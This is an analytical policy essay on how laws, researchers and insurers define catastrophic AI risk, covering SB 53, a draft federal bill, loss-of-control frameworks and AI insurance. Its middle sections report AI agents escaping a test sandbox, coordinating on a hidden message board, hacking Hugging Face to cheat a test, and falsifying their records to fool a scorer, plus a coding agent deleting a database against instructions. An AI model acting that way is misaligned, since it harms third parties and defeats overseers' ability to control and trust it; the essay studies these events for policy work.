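Anthropic (2026) took the opposite position on liability in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals for governments. It argued that complying with a federal safety regime shouldn't by itself give a company immunity or a safe harbour under state law.

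### Anthropic's draft and the power to halt a model

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had pitched a draft federal bill, the AEGIS Act, to members of Congress. The draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the threshold, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. The procedure would work like this:

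1. Independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a developer and its models. The developer may pay them, provided the payment doesn't depend on what they find.
2. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk of a listed kind must tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.
3. The department may ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model.
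4. The judge decides whether to order a suspension.

No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

Under Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill, a judge could act on a sufficient risk, without waiting for deaths. Developers would have to test their models and disclose the results whether or not anyone had found such a risk. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in* could give the impression that nothing would happen until 50 people had died.

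There are good reasons to set a higher bar for halting a model than for requiring a report. A suspension can cut off every customer at once, and an official might order one for political reasons. A hearing before a judge would force the government to show its evidence. Anthropic said that US export controls halted access to two of its models on June 12, 2026, and that it restored access on July 1, after the government lifted the restrictions, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. Whether Anthropic's draft bill would also prevent such export restrictions depends on how a court would read its ban on action by other agencies.

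The word "imminent" is harder to defend. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, but nobody is known to be trying. The possible harm is enormous, but a plot might take a year. If "imminent" means that an attack is about to happen, the judge couldn't halt the model until somebody had found the plot, and by then the plotters might have all the instructions they needed. SB 53 requires only a "material" risk, but it doesn't give anyone the power to halt a model.

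The draft also looks narrower than the framework Anthropic published four months earlier. One option in the framework would let an agency seek remedies, including fines and a ban on releasing further models, if a developer hadn't completed its required reports, if its evaluator wasn't qualified or independent, or if a model posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Imminence mattered only as a reason for faster or provisional measures. An Anthropic spokesperson nonetheless said the bill represented the framework's proposals, and the framework did suggest court enforcement as one safeguard against overreach.

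Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading AI companies had done. He considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill from Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would let the government stop the deployment of dangerous models. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a third bill on catastrophic risks.

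The draft's effect on state law is also in dispute. It would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including some of California's. Democrats have resisted proposals of this kind. In its June framework, Anthropic accepted federal override only if Congress enacted a regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest proposals. Critics say the AEGIS draft falls short of that standard. As of mid-October 2026, Congress had not passed any AI law and was out of session until after the midterm elections.

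### The legal thresholds on the researchers' scale

California treats 51 deaths and a loss of $1 billion as alternatives in one definition. On the scale that Saeri and colleagues used, the deaths are "substantial" and the loss is one level higher, "severe". The loss would have to be 100 times larger to reach "catastrophic".

The difference between 51 and 100 deaths also matters on this scale, because the "substantial" level ends at 99 casualties. An event that killed 100 people, the number in the first version of the RAISE Act and in the Illinois liability bill, would count as "severe".

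SB 53 and the researchers' scale differ most on injuries. If an autonomous cyberattack on a chemical plant seriously burned 51 people and killed nobody, the number of victims would be high enough for SB 53 to class the risk of such an attack as catastrophic. The researchers' scale rates moderate to severe injuries without deaths as "minor", its second-lowest level.

### Where the numbers come from

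SB 53 opens with 16 findings on why California wanted the law. They cover hacking, biological attacks, loss of control, and the wish to avoid burdening smaller companies. None gives a reason for choosing 50 people or $1 billion. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he called for regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He set up an expert group whose principles shaped SB 53, but the findings don't connect its work to either number.

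The drafters explained some of their other choices. In July 2025, a committee added an annual revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening small startups, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis July 2025* (2025). The final law raised the figure to $500 million for large developers. A legislator could look up which companies earn that much and see whom the rule would affect, but there is no comparable list of AI incidents with 40, 60 or 100 deaths.

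New York adopted California's thresholds in the deal between Hochul and Bores, and Illinois modelled its law on those of the other two states. Anthropic's framework recommends a definition in line with California's SB 53, for consistency with existing state law.

Some of the same people also worked on several of these texts. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 and SB 53. Nathan Calvin worked with him on SB 1047, according to Encode's page *Nathan Calvin*, and is now general counsel at Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Agreement between the texts is therefore weak evidence that 50 people and $1 billion are the right thresholds, because the drafters of the later texts didn't choose those numbers independently.

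The lack of a justification for the threshold does little harm when the law imposes a duty to publish, because a developer would run much the same tests for bioweapons and hacking whether the threshold was 50 people or 80. It matters more when a judge has to decide whether to halt a model, or whether 100 families can sue. The losing side can then reasonably ask why the threshold was set at that number, and pointing out that California used it first is a poor answer.

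SB 53 also provides no regular way to correct the thresholds. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer every year, but it isn't required to review the definition of catastrophic risk. In New York, the office that administers the RAISE Act can recommend changes to any part of it in its annual reports, which begin in 2028. Inflation will gradually lower California's money threshold in real terms, while the threshold for deaths and injuries will stay at 51. At 3% inflation a year, $1 billion would buy about half as much in 2049 as when Newsom signed the law.

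## Catastrophe as loss of human control

Many AI safety researchers would put an event in the highest class of severity if a capable AI system acts outside its developer's control and nobody can reliably stop it, regardless of how much damage the system has done so far. Similarly, air traffic controllers treat a hijacking as an emergency even if the plane is flying level and every passenger is safe, because the pilots no longer decide where it goes.

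Proponents of this definition argue that past damage is a poor guide to what an uncontrolled system will do next. After a factory explosion, the worst is usually over and investigators can count the victims. An AI system that has escaped control can go on acting, and it may do most of its harm after people can no longer prevent it. In that case, a threshold of 51 deaths would identify the catastrophe too late for anyone to stop it.

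It may also be hard to tell when people lost control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) call this a "creeping problem" in the *Loss of Control Playbook*, written for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. They describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems already have, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a disaster once something goes wrong. The trigger could be a system with aims its developers never intended or an ordinary malfunction, so preventing unintended aims wouldn't rule out a disaster.

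Not every loss of control is a catastrophe, and existing definitions of loss of control differ in what they cover. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report requires systems to be outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues compare the two using a coding assistant that deleted a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. Read literally, the EU definition covers this case because the user couldn't reliably direct the system, while the report's definition excludes it because regaining control was easy. Under the EU definition, treating every loss of control as a catastrophe would therefore put the deleted database in the same class as an AI takeover.

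### Three degrees of loss of control

Stix and colleagues separate such cases into three degrees.

| Degree | What it covers | Economic loss | Published scenarios at this degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience that is fairly easy to contain | Below about $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering that people can contain, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost | From about $1.4 billion up to an existential catastrophe | 8 |
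| Strict loss of control | The most severe and permanent harm, such as human extinction | About $550 trillion, as an illustration | 4 |

The deleted database is a deviation, and so is a purchase that OpenAI's Operator agent made after its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Stix and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for the other two degrees.

The degree of loss of control in an event depends on the event's severity and persistence. Severity is how many people it affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more harm and to stop whatever it has already set off. If an AI system helped release a virus, engineers might switch the system off in a minute, but the epidemic could continue for years.

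To find out what researchers meant by loss of control, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four published definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. Four of these ended in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four involved a war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

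For half of the 12 scenarios, they used existing cost estimates for the same event or a very similar one. For the other half, they made rough calculations of their own. The results ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion, and they converted each cost in dollars into a score with this formula:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A cost of $1 scores 0 and a cost of $550 trillion scores 100. Each tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points. A score of 62 separates a deviation from a bounded loss of control, and the least costly of the 12 scenarios scores 71.

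That boundary comes from a 2011 US government assessment of national threats, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses. Stix and colleagues adjusted the figure for inflation. The same assessment set a lower threshold, $100 million, for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. If an AI agent did $500 million of damage to a power grid, the Playbook would class the event as a deviation, although the US assessment would have counted a cyberattack of that size as a national-level event.

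### Why money is a weak proxy

Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence because the published scenarios rarely describe persistence in detail. Every scenario therefore lies on the diagonal of their graph, so the second axis adds no information. They acknowledge that money may not be a perfect proxy, but argue that the two measures are roughly equivalent for these 12 scenarios.

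In other cases, the persistence score could fail to reflect how hard an AI system is to stop. A system might copy itself onto servers that its developer can't find and then do nothing harmful for a year. Its persistence score would be very low because it had cost almost nothing, even though nobody could stop it. A trading system that destroyed $50 billion in ten minutes before the exchange cut it off would score 73, even though it was easy to stop.

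The need for a cost estimate also affected which scenarios Stix and colleagues graphed. They left out human disempowerment, in which people lose their influence over the future, because it was too uncertain for their method, though many people would consider it the clearest example of losing control. They say the sample may also be slightly distorted because extinction is unusually easy to put a price on.

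All 12 scenarios are above the $1.4 billion boundary, and Stix and colleagues infer that "loss of control" doesn't cover anything smaller. Twelve scenarios are weak evidence for that, and people who write about future AI disasters have little reason to describe minor ones, so the lack of small cases may reflect those writers' interests more than the scope of the concept.

The three degrees are still useful as descriptions, and Stix and colleagues don't claim the boundaries are exact. But once cost decides the degree, loss of control becomes another dollar threshold, which can't be used to identify a dangerous escape before it becomes expensive.

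### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Agents running on those models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for ways to cheat on the test, and nobody had told them to attack another company.

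METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated through an unauthorised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine and had the right to redact non-public information. Its response to the breach was outside the investigation's scope. The investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

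Neither company reported deaths or injuries. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. The company was then still checking whether the breach had affected customers' data. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirmed that the agents had obtained limited private data, and said the events had not affected OpenAI's own customer data or products. Neither statement gives a figure for the cost.

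The breach harmed Hugging Face, which had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists. In KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Nathan Calvin of Encode called it the first very big case of a highly capable model escaping in a way that "actually harmed a third party". That harm makes the breach an AI incident in the OECD's terms, and a near miss only in relation to some much more severe harm.

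Other breaches came to light the same year. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that Anthropic's Claude models had left their test environments and got into three outside organisations. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that Meta had disclosed unauthorised access by its own systems. It also reported that Reuters had linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May.

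Judged by its cost, the Hugging Face breach would be a deviation in the Playbook's terms. But a deviation is also supposed to be simple to stop at little or no cost, and this breach wasn't. After the agents caused an outage, OpenAI's security team in early July blocked one of their routes and rebuilt the affected system, which happened to wipe their message board. By July 8 the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet. They were still breaking into OpenAI's own network on July 19, when a security alert led the company to investigate and start shutting down the tests. A graph that uses one dollar estimate for both axes could not show that the breach was more persistent than its cost suggests.

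### Critical safety incidents under SB 53

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The law lists four kinds of incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives the first three, and the fourth covers deception by a model.

| Kind of critical safety incident | Does the Hugging Face breach qualify? |
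|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or their modification or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | No, because there were no reported deaths or injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Almost certainly not, because the reported harm is far below the law's threshold |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | No, because there were no reported deaths or injuries |
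| A frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The third item in SB 53's list of reportable incidents covers loss of control only when someone is injured or killed. A developer would have to report an escaped model that injured one technician, but the item wouldn't apply if 700 agents attacked another company and injured nobody.

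The second item depends on the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The breach fits the kinds of conduct in that definition well, but it did not cause enough harm to qualify. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control.

The fourth item requires no harm, so whether it applies depends on whether the agents' conduct met its conditions. The statute makes an exception only for deception, and only when the developer is running an evaluation designed to elicit that deception. OpenAI's test measured hacking skill, not whether the models would deceive OpenAI. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local described reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation, but the statute's exception is narrower than either outlet described.

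METR found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. They did this to fool an automated scorer, but OpenAI's staff might have relied on the same records to monitor them. A lawyer could argue that this deception subverted the company's monitoring. OpenAI could reply that the falsification was small in scale, aimed at a test score, and not evidence of a greater risk of mass deaths. The case for reporting the breach was stronger than it seemed from the public debate, but far from certain, because the law doesn't define how much extra risk is "material".

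State officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. METR published its findings about the falsified records 16 days later. Snow's office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is sensible, but it doesn't quite answer the criticism, because the attackers in this case were the AI company's own models.

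The legislature's stated purpose was broader than the final list. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the reporting system was meant to ensure that the state tracked "severe or high-risk events". Three of the four items on the list, however, apply only after someone has suffered harm. The Hugging Face breach was high-risk but not severe.

The state might still learn about such a breach from large developers' summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. These are normally due every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But developers only have to summarise their assessments, so they could comply without giving a full account of any particular event. The summaries are also confidential under the bill text published by the law firm Sidley Austin, so the public wouldn't see them.

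### Proposals to change the law

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considered it strong but didn't think the work was finished. He told Mission Local he believed his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach because it had several possible triggers. Calvin told the same outlet that SB 1047 would have let the state start work on mandatory audits and on a duty to prevent losses of control. Nobody can test these claims, because Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. But a developer can't report something it hasn't noticed, so audits would at least address a weakness that a wider reporting duty would not.

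OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, called for changes to SB 53 on August 21, 2026. It was the first major AI developer to do so, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). The company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger protection against models bypassing a developer's internal security.

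The first proposal would be a substantial change because it would apply to conduct that *could* cause harm, with no injury or dollar threshold. But the wording quoted in the press calls for monitoring and doesn't mention reporting to the state. It also covers only conduct that affects other organisations, so it would exclude the part of the episode in which the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

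Some legislators wanted faster action than an amendment could provide. In September, Wiener and the sponsors of the New York and Illinois laws, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, called the breach a "warning shot" and asked AI companies to agree on a pace of development that outsiders could verify (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). In November, California published recommendations for AI safety legislation that included security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026).

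### Warnings and false alarms

The weeks before the Hugging Face breach provide some of the strongest evidence for taking near misses seriously, because the warning signs appeared before anyone reported harm. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the security incident in early July didn't understand how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

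Near misses matter even more if a later loss of control might be irreversible. Investigators could learn from the July breach because OpenAI regained control and shared the agents' records. After an irreversible loss of control, investigators might have no records they could trust.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, thinks the warnings may not stay so clear, because later groups of agents could cover their tracks better and companies could play down what happened. Writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she says that, compared with the cheating by AI agents that was publicly known six months earlier, the breach feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company.

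"More than halfway" is an impression, since nobody has a scale for the distance to an AI takeover. Cotra also says that the agents weren't trying very hard to hide, which could mean that better-hidden agents are a real danger, or that these ones had no goal beyond their test. A reader of her essay asked why OpenAI hadn't used computers with no internet connection. If that would have prevented the breach, the breach is as much evidence of OpenAI's poor precautions as of how hard AI is to control. It is still worrying that a leading AI company didn't take a precaution that an outsider thought of immediately.

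Critics of a broad definition worry that "catastrophic" would describe both the Hugging Face breach, a clean-up at one company, and the extinction of humanity. Officials who respond urgently to a reported catastrophe and find that the main task is replacing passwords may respond more slowly next time. Stix and colleagues warn of "crying wolf" for this reason, and fear that false alarms would make people dismiss loss of control as speculation. But they say that some small, contained deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine" for much worse events.

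Responders could also receive far too many alerts. AI agents often cheat, usually in simple ways such as finding an answer on a public website. Suppose a developer runs a million agent tasks a day, and the agent exceeds its limits in one of every thousand. That would produce 365,000 alerts a year. If ten of them were early signs of a serious breach, responders would be looking for one alert in every 36,500.

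What happened at OpenAI in May supports both sides. The early signs were real, but somebody saw them, and the information had too little effect on the people who handled the later incident. Sending those people thousands of equally urgent alerts would have made the important ones harder to find.

The two sides also disagree about what the breach could have become. One side sees a near miss for something much larger because of the access the agents gained. Many people use the models and datasets on Hugging Face's site, so agents that tampered with them might have spread harm widely. The other side sees an elaborate attempt to cheat on a test, because the agents' aim was narrow. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models or datasets, but the lack of damage doesn't settle which view is right, because the disagreement is about what could have happened.

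### A separate class for serious near misses

One compromise is to keep "catastrophic" for severe harm that has occurred and create a separate class for events that came close. The OECD's "serious AI hazard" is a start, but it covers anything that could plausibly have led to a serious incident. A more precise class might have three conditions:

- the AI system acted outside the limits set by its developer or user
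- it gained access or abilities that could have led to severe harm
- the developer's normal safeguards failed to stop it in time

The Hugging Face breach meets all three. Operator's unwanted purchase fails the second, because a shopping agent with one customer's payment details can't do severe harm. An incident at Anthropic in April is harder to classify. According to KQED, a researcher challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. The model did so, then found a way to reach the wider internet. The escape was part of the challenge, but the extra step apparently wasn't, and experts could disagree about how much harm it could have caused.

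The events at OpenAI in late May are a more important test, because a warning system is most useful before a breach. The agents had reached the internet without permission, but they didn't attack Hugging Face until July. If the second condition required access to another organisation's systems, the May events wouldn't qualify, and the new class would have given no warning of the attack. If any unauthorised use of the internet were enough, the class could include many trivial cases.

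It would help to have two levels of review, with a developer's own staff reviewing every case of unauthorised access and the state receiving reports only of the serious ones. But the state would depend on the developer to recognise which cases were serious, and OpenAI failed to do this in May and early July. Outside auditors could check a sample of the cases the developer chose not to report.

A report on a near miss also needs different information from a report on a disaster, because investigators can learn very little from the amount of damage. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has proposed questions for independent investigators, including which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's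 planned fixes address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts first.

The name of the class may affect how much companies disclose, since a company would probably find it easier to admit to a near miss than to a catastrophe. When KQED reported on the breach in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures, though others may have had failures they didn't disclose. METR was similarly concerned about discouraging companies from inviting investigators, and acknowledges that this affected some decisions about how to write its report, though it stands by the conclusions.

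A near-miss class only suits events that are over. If an AI system is still running somewhere its developer can't reach, nobody yet knows whether the worst will happen. As with a hijacking, responders should treat it as an emergency before it has done any damage. However, they may not know whether an event is over. When Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had removed the attacker from its systems, the agents were still breaking into OpenAI's network, and OpenAI didn't notice for another three days.

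## Catastrophe as a loss that a company or its insurers cannot absorb

For company risk managers, the severity of a loss depends on who has to pay for it. A loss of $120 million could ruin a regional logistics company but barely show in a global bank's accounts. An AI failure can bankrupt a company, put its staff out of work and wipe out its owners' savings, while its customers switch to a competitor within a week and the rest of society notices nothing. SB 53 would not count such a loss as catastrophic, but a board that waited for the law's threshold of 51 deaths or $1 billion in damage before treating an AI failure as an emergency could lose the company long before then.

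Insurers use the word "catastrophe" differently. They can survive the ruin of one client, and worry more about thousands of clients claiming at once. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) put the insurance industry's threshold for a catastrophic loss at roughly hundreds of millions of dollars in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents. They note that many people in AI policy use "catastrophic risk" to mean something far larger, which they call "societal-scale" risk. As a rule of thumb, they start that category at $50 billion in losses.

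### What a company can lose

Risk managers often compare a possible loss with the company's equity, which is its assets minus its debts. A loss larger than that leaves the company owing more than it owns. A much smaller loss may also cause trouble, because many loan agreements let the lender demand repayment if the borrower's finances fall below an agreed level.

A loss can also be compared with the company's insurance limit, which is the most an insurer will pay under a policy, usually for all claims in a year combined. Boards also set a risk appetite, which is how much loss they are willing to accept in pursuit of the company's aims. One board might accept losing 5% of equity in a bad year and call a 25% loss catastrophic, while another with the same equity might call a 10% loss catastrophic. An outsider needs to know the board's threshold to interpret "catastrophic" in a company's risk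 register.

An AI failure can cost a company money in several ways at once. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reports that business interruption is commonly the largest part of a cyber insurance claim. If an agent corrupted an airline's booking system, for example, the airline would lose sales until engineers restored it.

Customers and other outsiders may then sue, and the company may have little chance of recovering its losses from the firm that supplied the model. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid it in the previous 12 months, according to CSIS, and other model providers offer comparable terms. A company that paid $2 million in fees over that period and faced a $120 million claim could therefore recover at most $2 million, even if a fault in the model caused the loss. Several providers make an exception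 for intellectual property claims and promise to cover their customers' costs.

Regulators can add fines, and insurance may cover little of them. Fines under the EU's AI Act can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The insurer QBE covers these fines only up to 2.5% of the policy's limit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*. On a policy with a $50 million limit, that would be $1.25 million. Settlements can be much larger than fines. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a copyright case.

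Shareholders may also sue the directors, claiming that they managed AI risks badly or misled investors about them. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by a British law firm, says that directors' and officers' insurance may cover such claims, subject to exclusions. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that an insurer could sometimes deny this cover if someone had reported the safety problem internally. Directors who ignored a warning could then have to pay for their own defence.

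### A $120 million liability

Consider an invented payroll company whose AI agent sends thousands of salaries to the wrong accounts. The company has $150 million in equity and an AI insurance policy with a $50 million limit. After a trial, it owes its customers $120 million. Ignoring tax, legal costs and any part of the claim that the company must pay before the insurance starts, the sums are:

| Item | Amount |
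|---|---|
| Liability | $120 million |
| Insurer pays | $50 million |
| Uninsured loss | $70 million |
| Uninsured loss as a share of equity | 47% |
| Equity left | $80 million |

The company remains solvent, but with little more than half its equity. If the insurer successfully argued that an exclusion applied, the company would have to pay the full $120 million, or 80% of its equity. A second failure of the same size in the same year would bankrupt it, because the first claim would have used up the insurance limit and the second loss would exceed the remaining $80 million in equity.

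For a company with $15 billion in equity, the same uninsured loss would be less than 0.5% of its equity, though the customers would have suffered the same harm in both cases.

### Many losses from one cause

Kevin Kalinich of Aon, a large insurance broker, told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a misfiring AI agent at one company. He said they couldn't absorb a mistake by an AI provider that caused a thousand losses at once. CSIS quotes him as saying "1,000 or 10,000 losses".

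The size of each loss also matters. Insurers could pay for a thousand losses of $1 million, which come to $1 billion, but a thousand losses of $400 million come to $400 billion, eight times the level at which Trout and colleagues consider private insurance nearly impossible. Kalinich is one of their co-authors, and even his single $400 million loss would meet their threshold for a catastrophe. The insurance industry therefore uses "catastrophic" for some losses that it can absorb.

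Insurers can promise large payments in return for small premiums because most of their customers don't claim in the same year. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists six conditions that make a risk insurable, including that losses are independent and that the largest possible loss is bounded.

The importance of independence is easiest to see with numbers. Imagine that an insurer covers 10,000 firms, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of losing $1 million because of an AI failure. The insurer's expected cost is:

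10,000 × 0.001 × $1 million = $10 million

If the failures are independent, about ten firms will claim in a typical year. The standard deviation, which measures how far the yearly cost tends to fall from the average, is:

√(10,000 × 0.001 × 0.999) × $1 million ≈ $3.2 million

If the insurer charged each firm $1,500 a year, it would collect $15 million, enough to cover the claims in about 19 years out of 20.

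Now suppose all 10,000 firms depend on one model, and any fault in it affects either all of them or none. The expected cost is still $10 million a year. But in 999 years out of 1,000 no firm claims, and in the remaining year the firms claim $10 billion in total. The insurer would need about 667 years to collect that much in premiums.

| | Independent failures | Fully correlated failures |
|---|---|---|
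| Expected yearly cost | $10 million | $10 million |
| Standard deviation | About $3 million | About $316 million |
| Cost in a 1-in-200 bad year | About $19 million | Nothing |
| Cost in a 1-in-1,000 bad year | About $21 million | $10 billion |

The third row matters to regulators because rules on how much capital insurers must hold typically use a loss expected once in 200 years, according to Trout and colleagues. If regulators applied that standard only to these 10,000 policies, they would require more capital for the safer portfolio. They would also miss the $10 billion loss, because it has only a one in 1,000 chance of happening.

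Real portfolios fall between the two columns. Three providers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) account for more than 80% of business use of the large AI models that companies build products on. If 8,000 of the 10,000 firms were split evenly among these three, a fault that affected every customer of one provider would cost the insurer about $2.7 billion.

Most faults would probably affect fewer customers than that. Each provider runs several kinds of model with different weaknesses, and Trout and colleagues say that most companies that build AI applications keep a backup from another provider. A backup is very useful in an outage but less so when a model keeps running and gives plausible wrong answers, because nobody knows to switch.

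Companies that use different AI models can still suffer losses from the same cause. For example, an appeals court could rule that businesses are liable for everything their AI agents do, which would raise the expected claims of every insured company at once. Trout and colleagues note that the US liability insurance market nearly collapsed in the 1980s, partly because legal doctrine changed unexpectedly.

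Bolivar reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* that such failures could spread across industries and countries through the shared use of popular models. An insurer can reduce its exposure to hurricanes by selling fewer policies in Florida, but reducing its exposure to one AI model is harder. Insurers often don't know which models their customers use, so they may not notice that thousands of apparently unrelated companies depend on the same one.

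### AIUC's $100 billion scenario

Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the US economy several trillion dollars over five years. They assumed the $100 billion figure rather than calculating it from a model of AI losses. For the wider cost, they point to studies of catastrophic cyberattacks and to the aftermath of September 11, 2001.

After the September 11 attacks in 2001, insurers began to exclude terrorism from their policies. Airlines grounded planes, and builders had to halt major projects because banks often required insurance for loans. Trout and colleagues fear that an AI disaster could similarly lead insurers to withdraw cover, companies to stop using AI, and investors to sell their shares in AI companies.

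The comparison with the 2001 attacks supports this account of how a panic might spread better than it supports a loss in the trillions. Trout and colleagues put the loss of life and property in the attacks at $56 billion in 2026 dollars and the total cost at about $150 billion, which is less than three times the direct damage. Turning $100 billion into $3 trillion would require a factor of 30. They argue that the slump after 2001 could have been much worse without federal help, and that the US economy now depends heavily on investment in AI. Both points are reasons to expect a higher factor than in 2001, but neither shows that it should be 30.

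AIUC shows its calculation for a different figure, the $200 billion in output that it says the US could lose over a decade if poor insurance slows the adoption of AI. It started from an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI would raise US output by up to 5.4% over ten years, then scaled that gain up and down with a score for how well prepared the country is. This calculation doesn't involve a disaster, so it doesn't support the $100 billion scenario.

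In *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, Rosanes describes the $100 billion as a scenario, not a forecast. AIUC makes money when companies buy specialist AI insurance, so some people in the industry suspect it of exaggerating. The report has 37 authors, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Aon and QBE, but only Trout, who works for AIUC, endorses every claim in it, so the other names add less support for the scenario than they might seem to.

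### Exclusions and limits in 2026

Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies that neither include nor exclude AI, which insurers call "silent" cover. Insurers did not intend to cover this risk and never set a price for it, and some are now trying to remove it from their policies.

Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes standard policy wording for US insurers. In January 2026 it introduced optional wording that excludes generative AI from general liability insurance, which covers a business when it injures someone or damages their property. ISO's definition includes any machine-learning system that can create "content or responses", so it applies to both a program that drafts emails and an agent that moves money. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that ISO is considering separate exclusions for agents.

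An insurer can have an AI exclusion available without using it. The insurer AIG says it adopts ISO's standard forms automatically, and it told regulators it had no plans to use the AI exclusions it had proposed. CSIS cites a report that state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI, but that figure doesn't measure how many policies now contain an exclusion.

How an exclusion is worded can matter more than whether a policy has one. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to bar claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If a bakery's delivery van hit a cyclist, and the cyclist's lawyer alleged that AI had planned the route, the insurer could try to refuse the claim even if the driver had caused the crash by looking at a phone.

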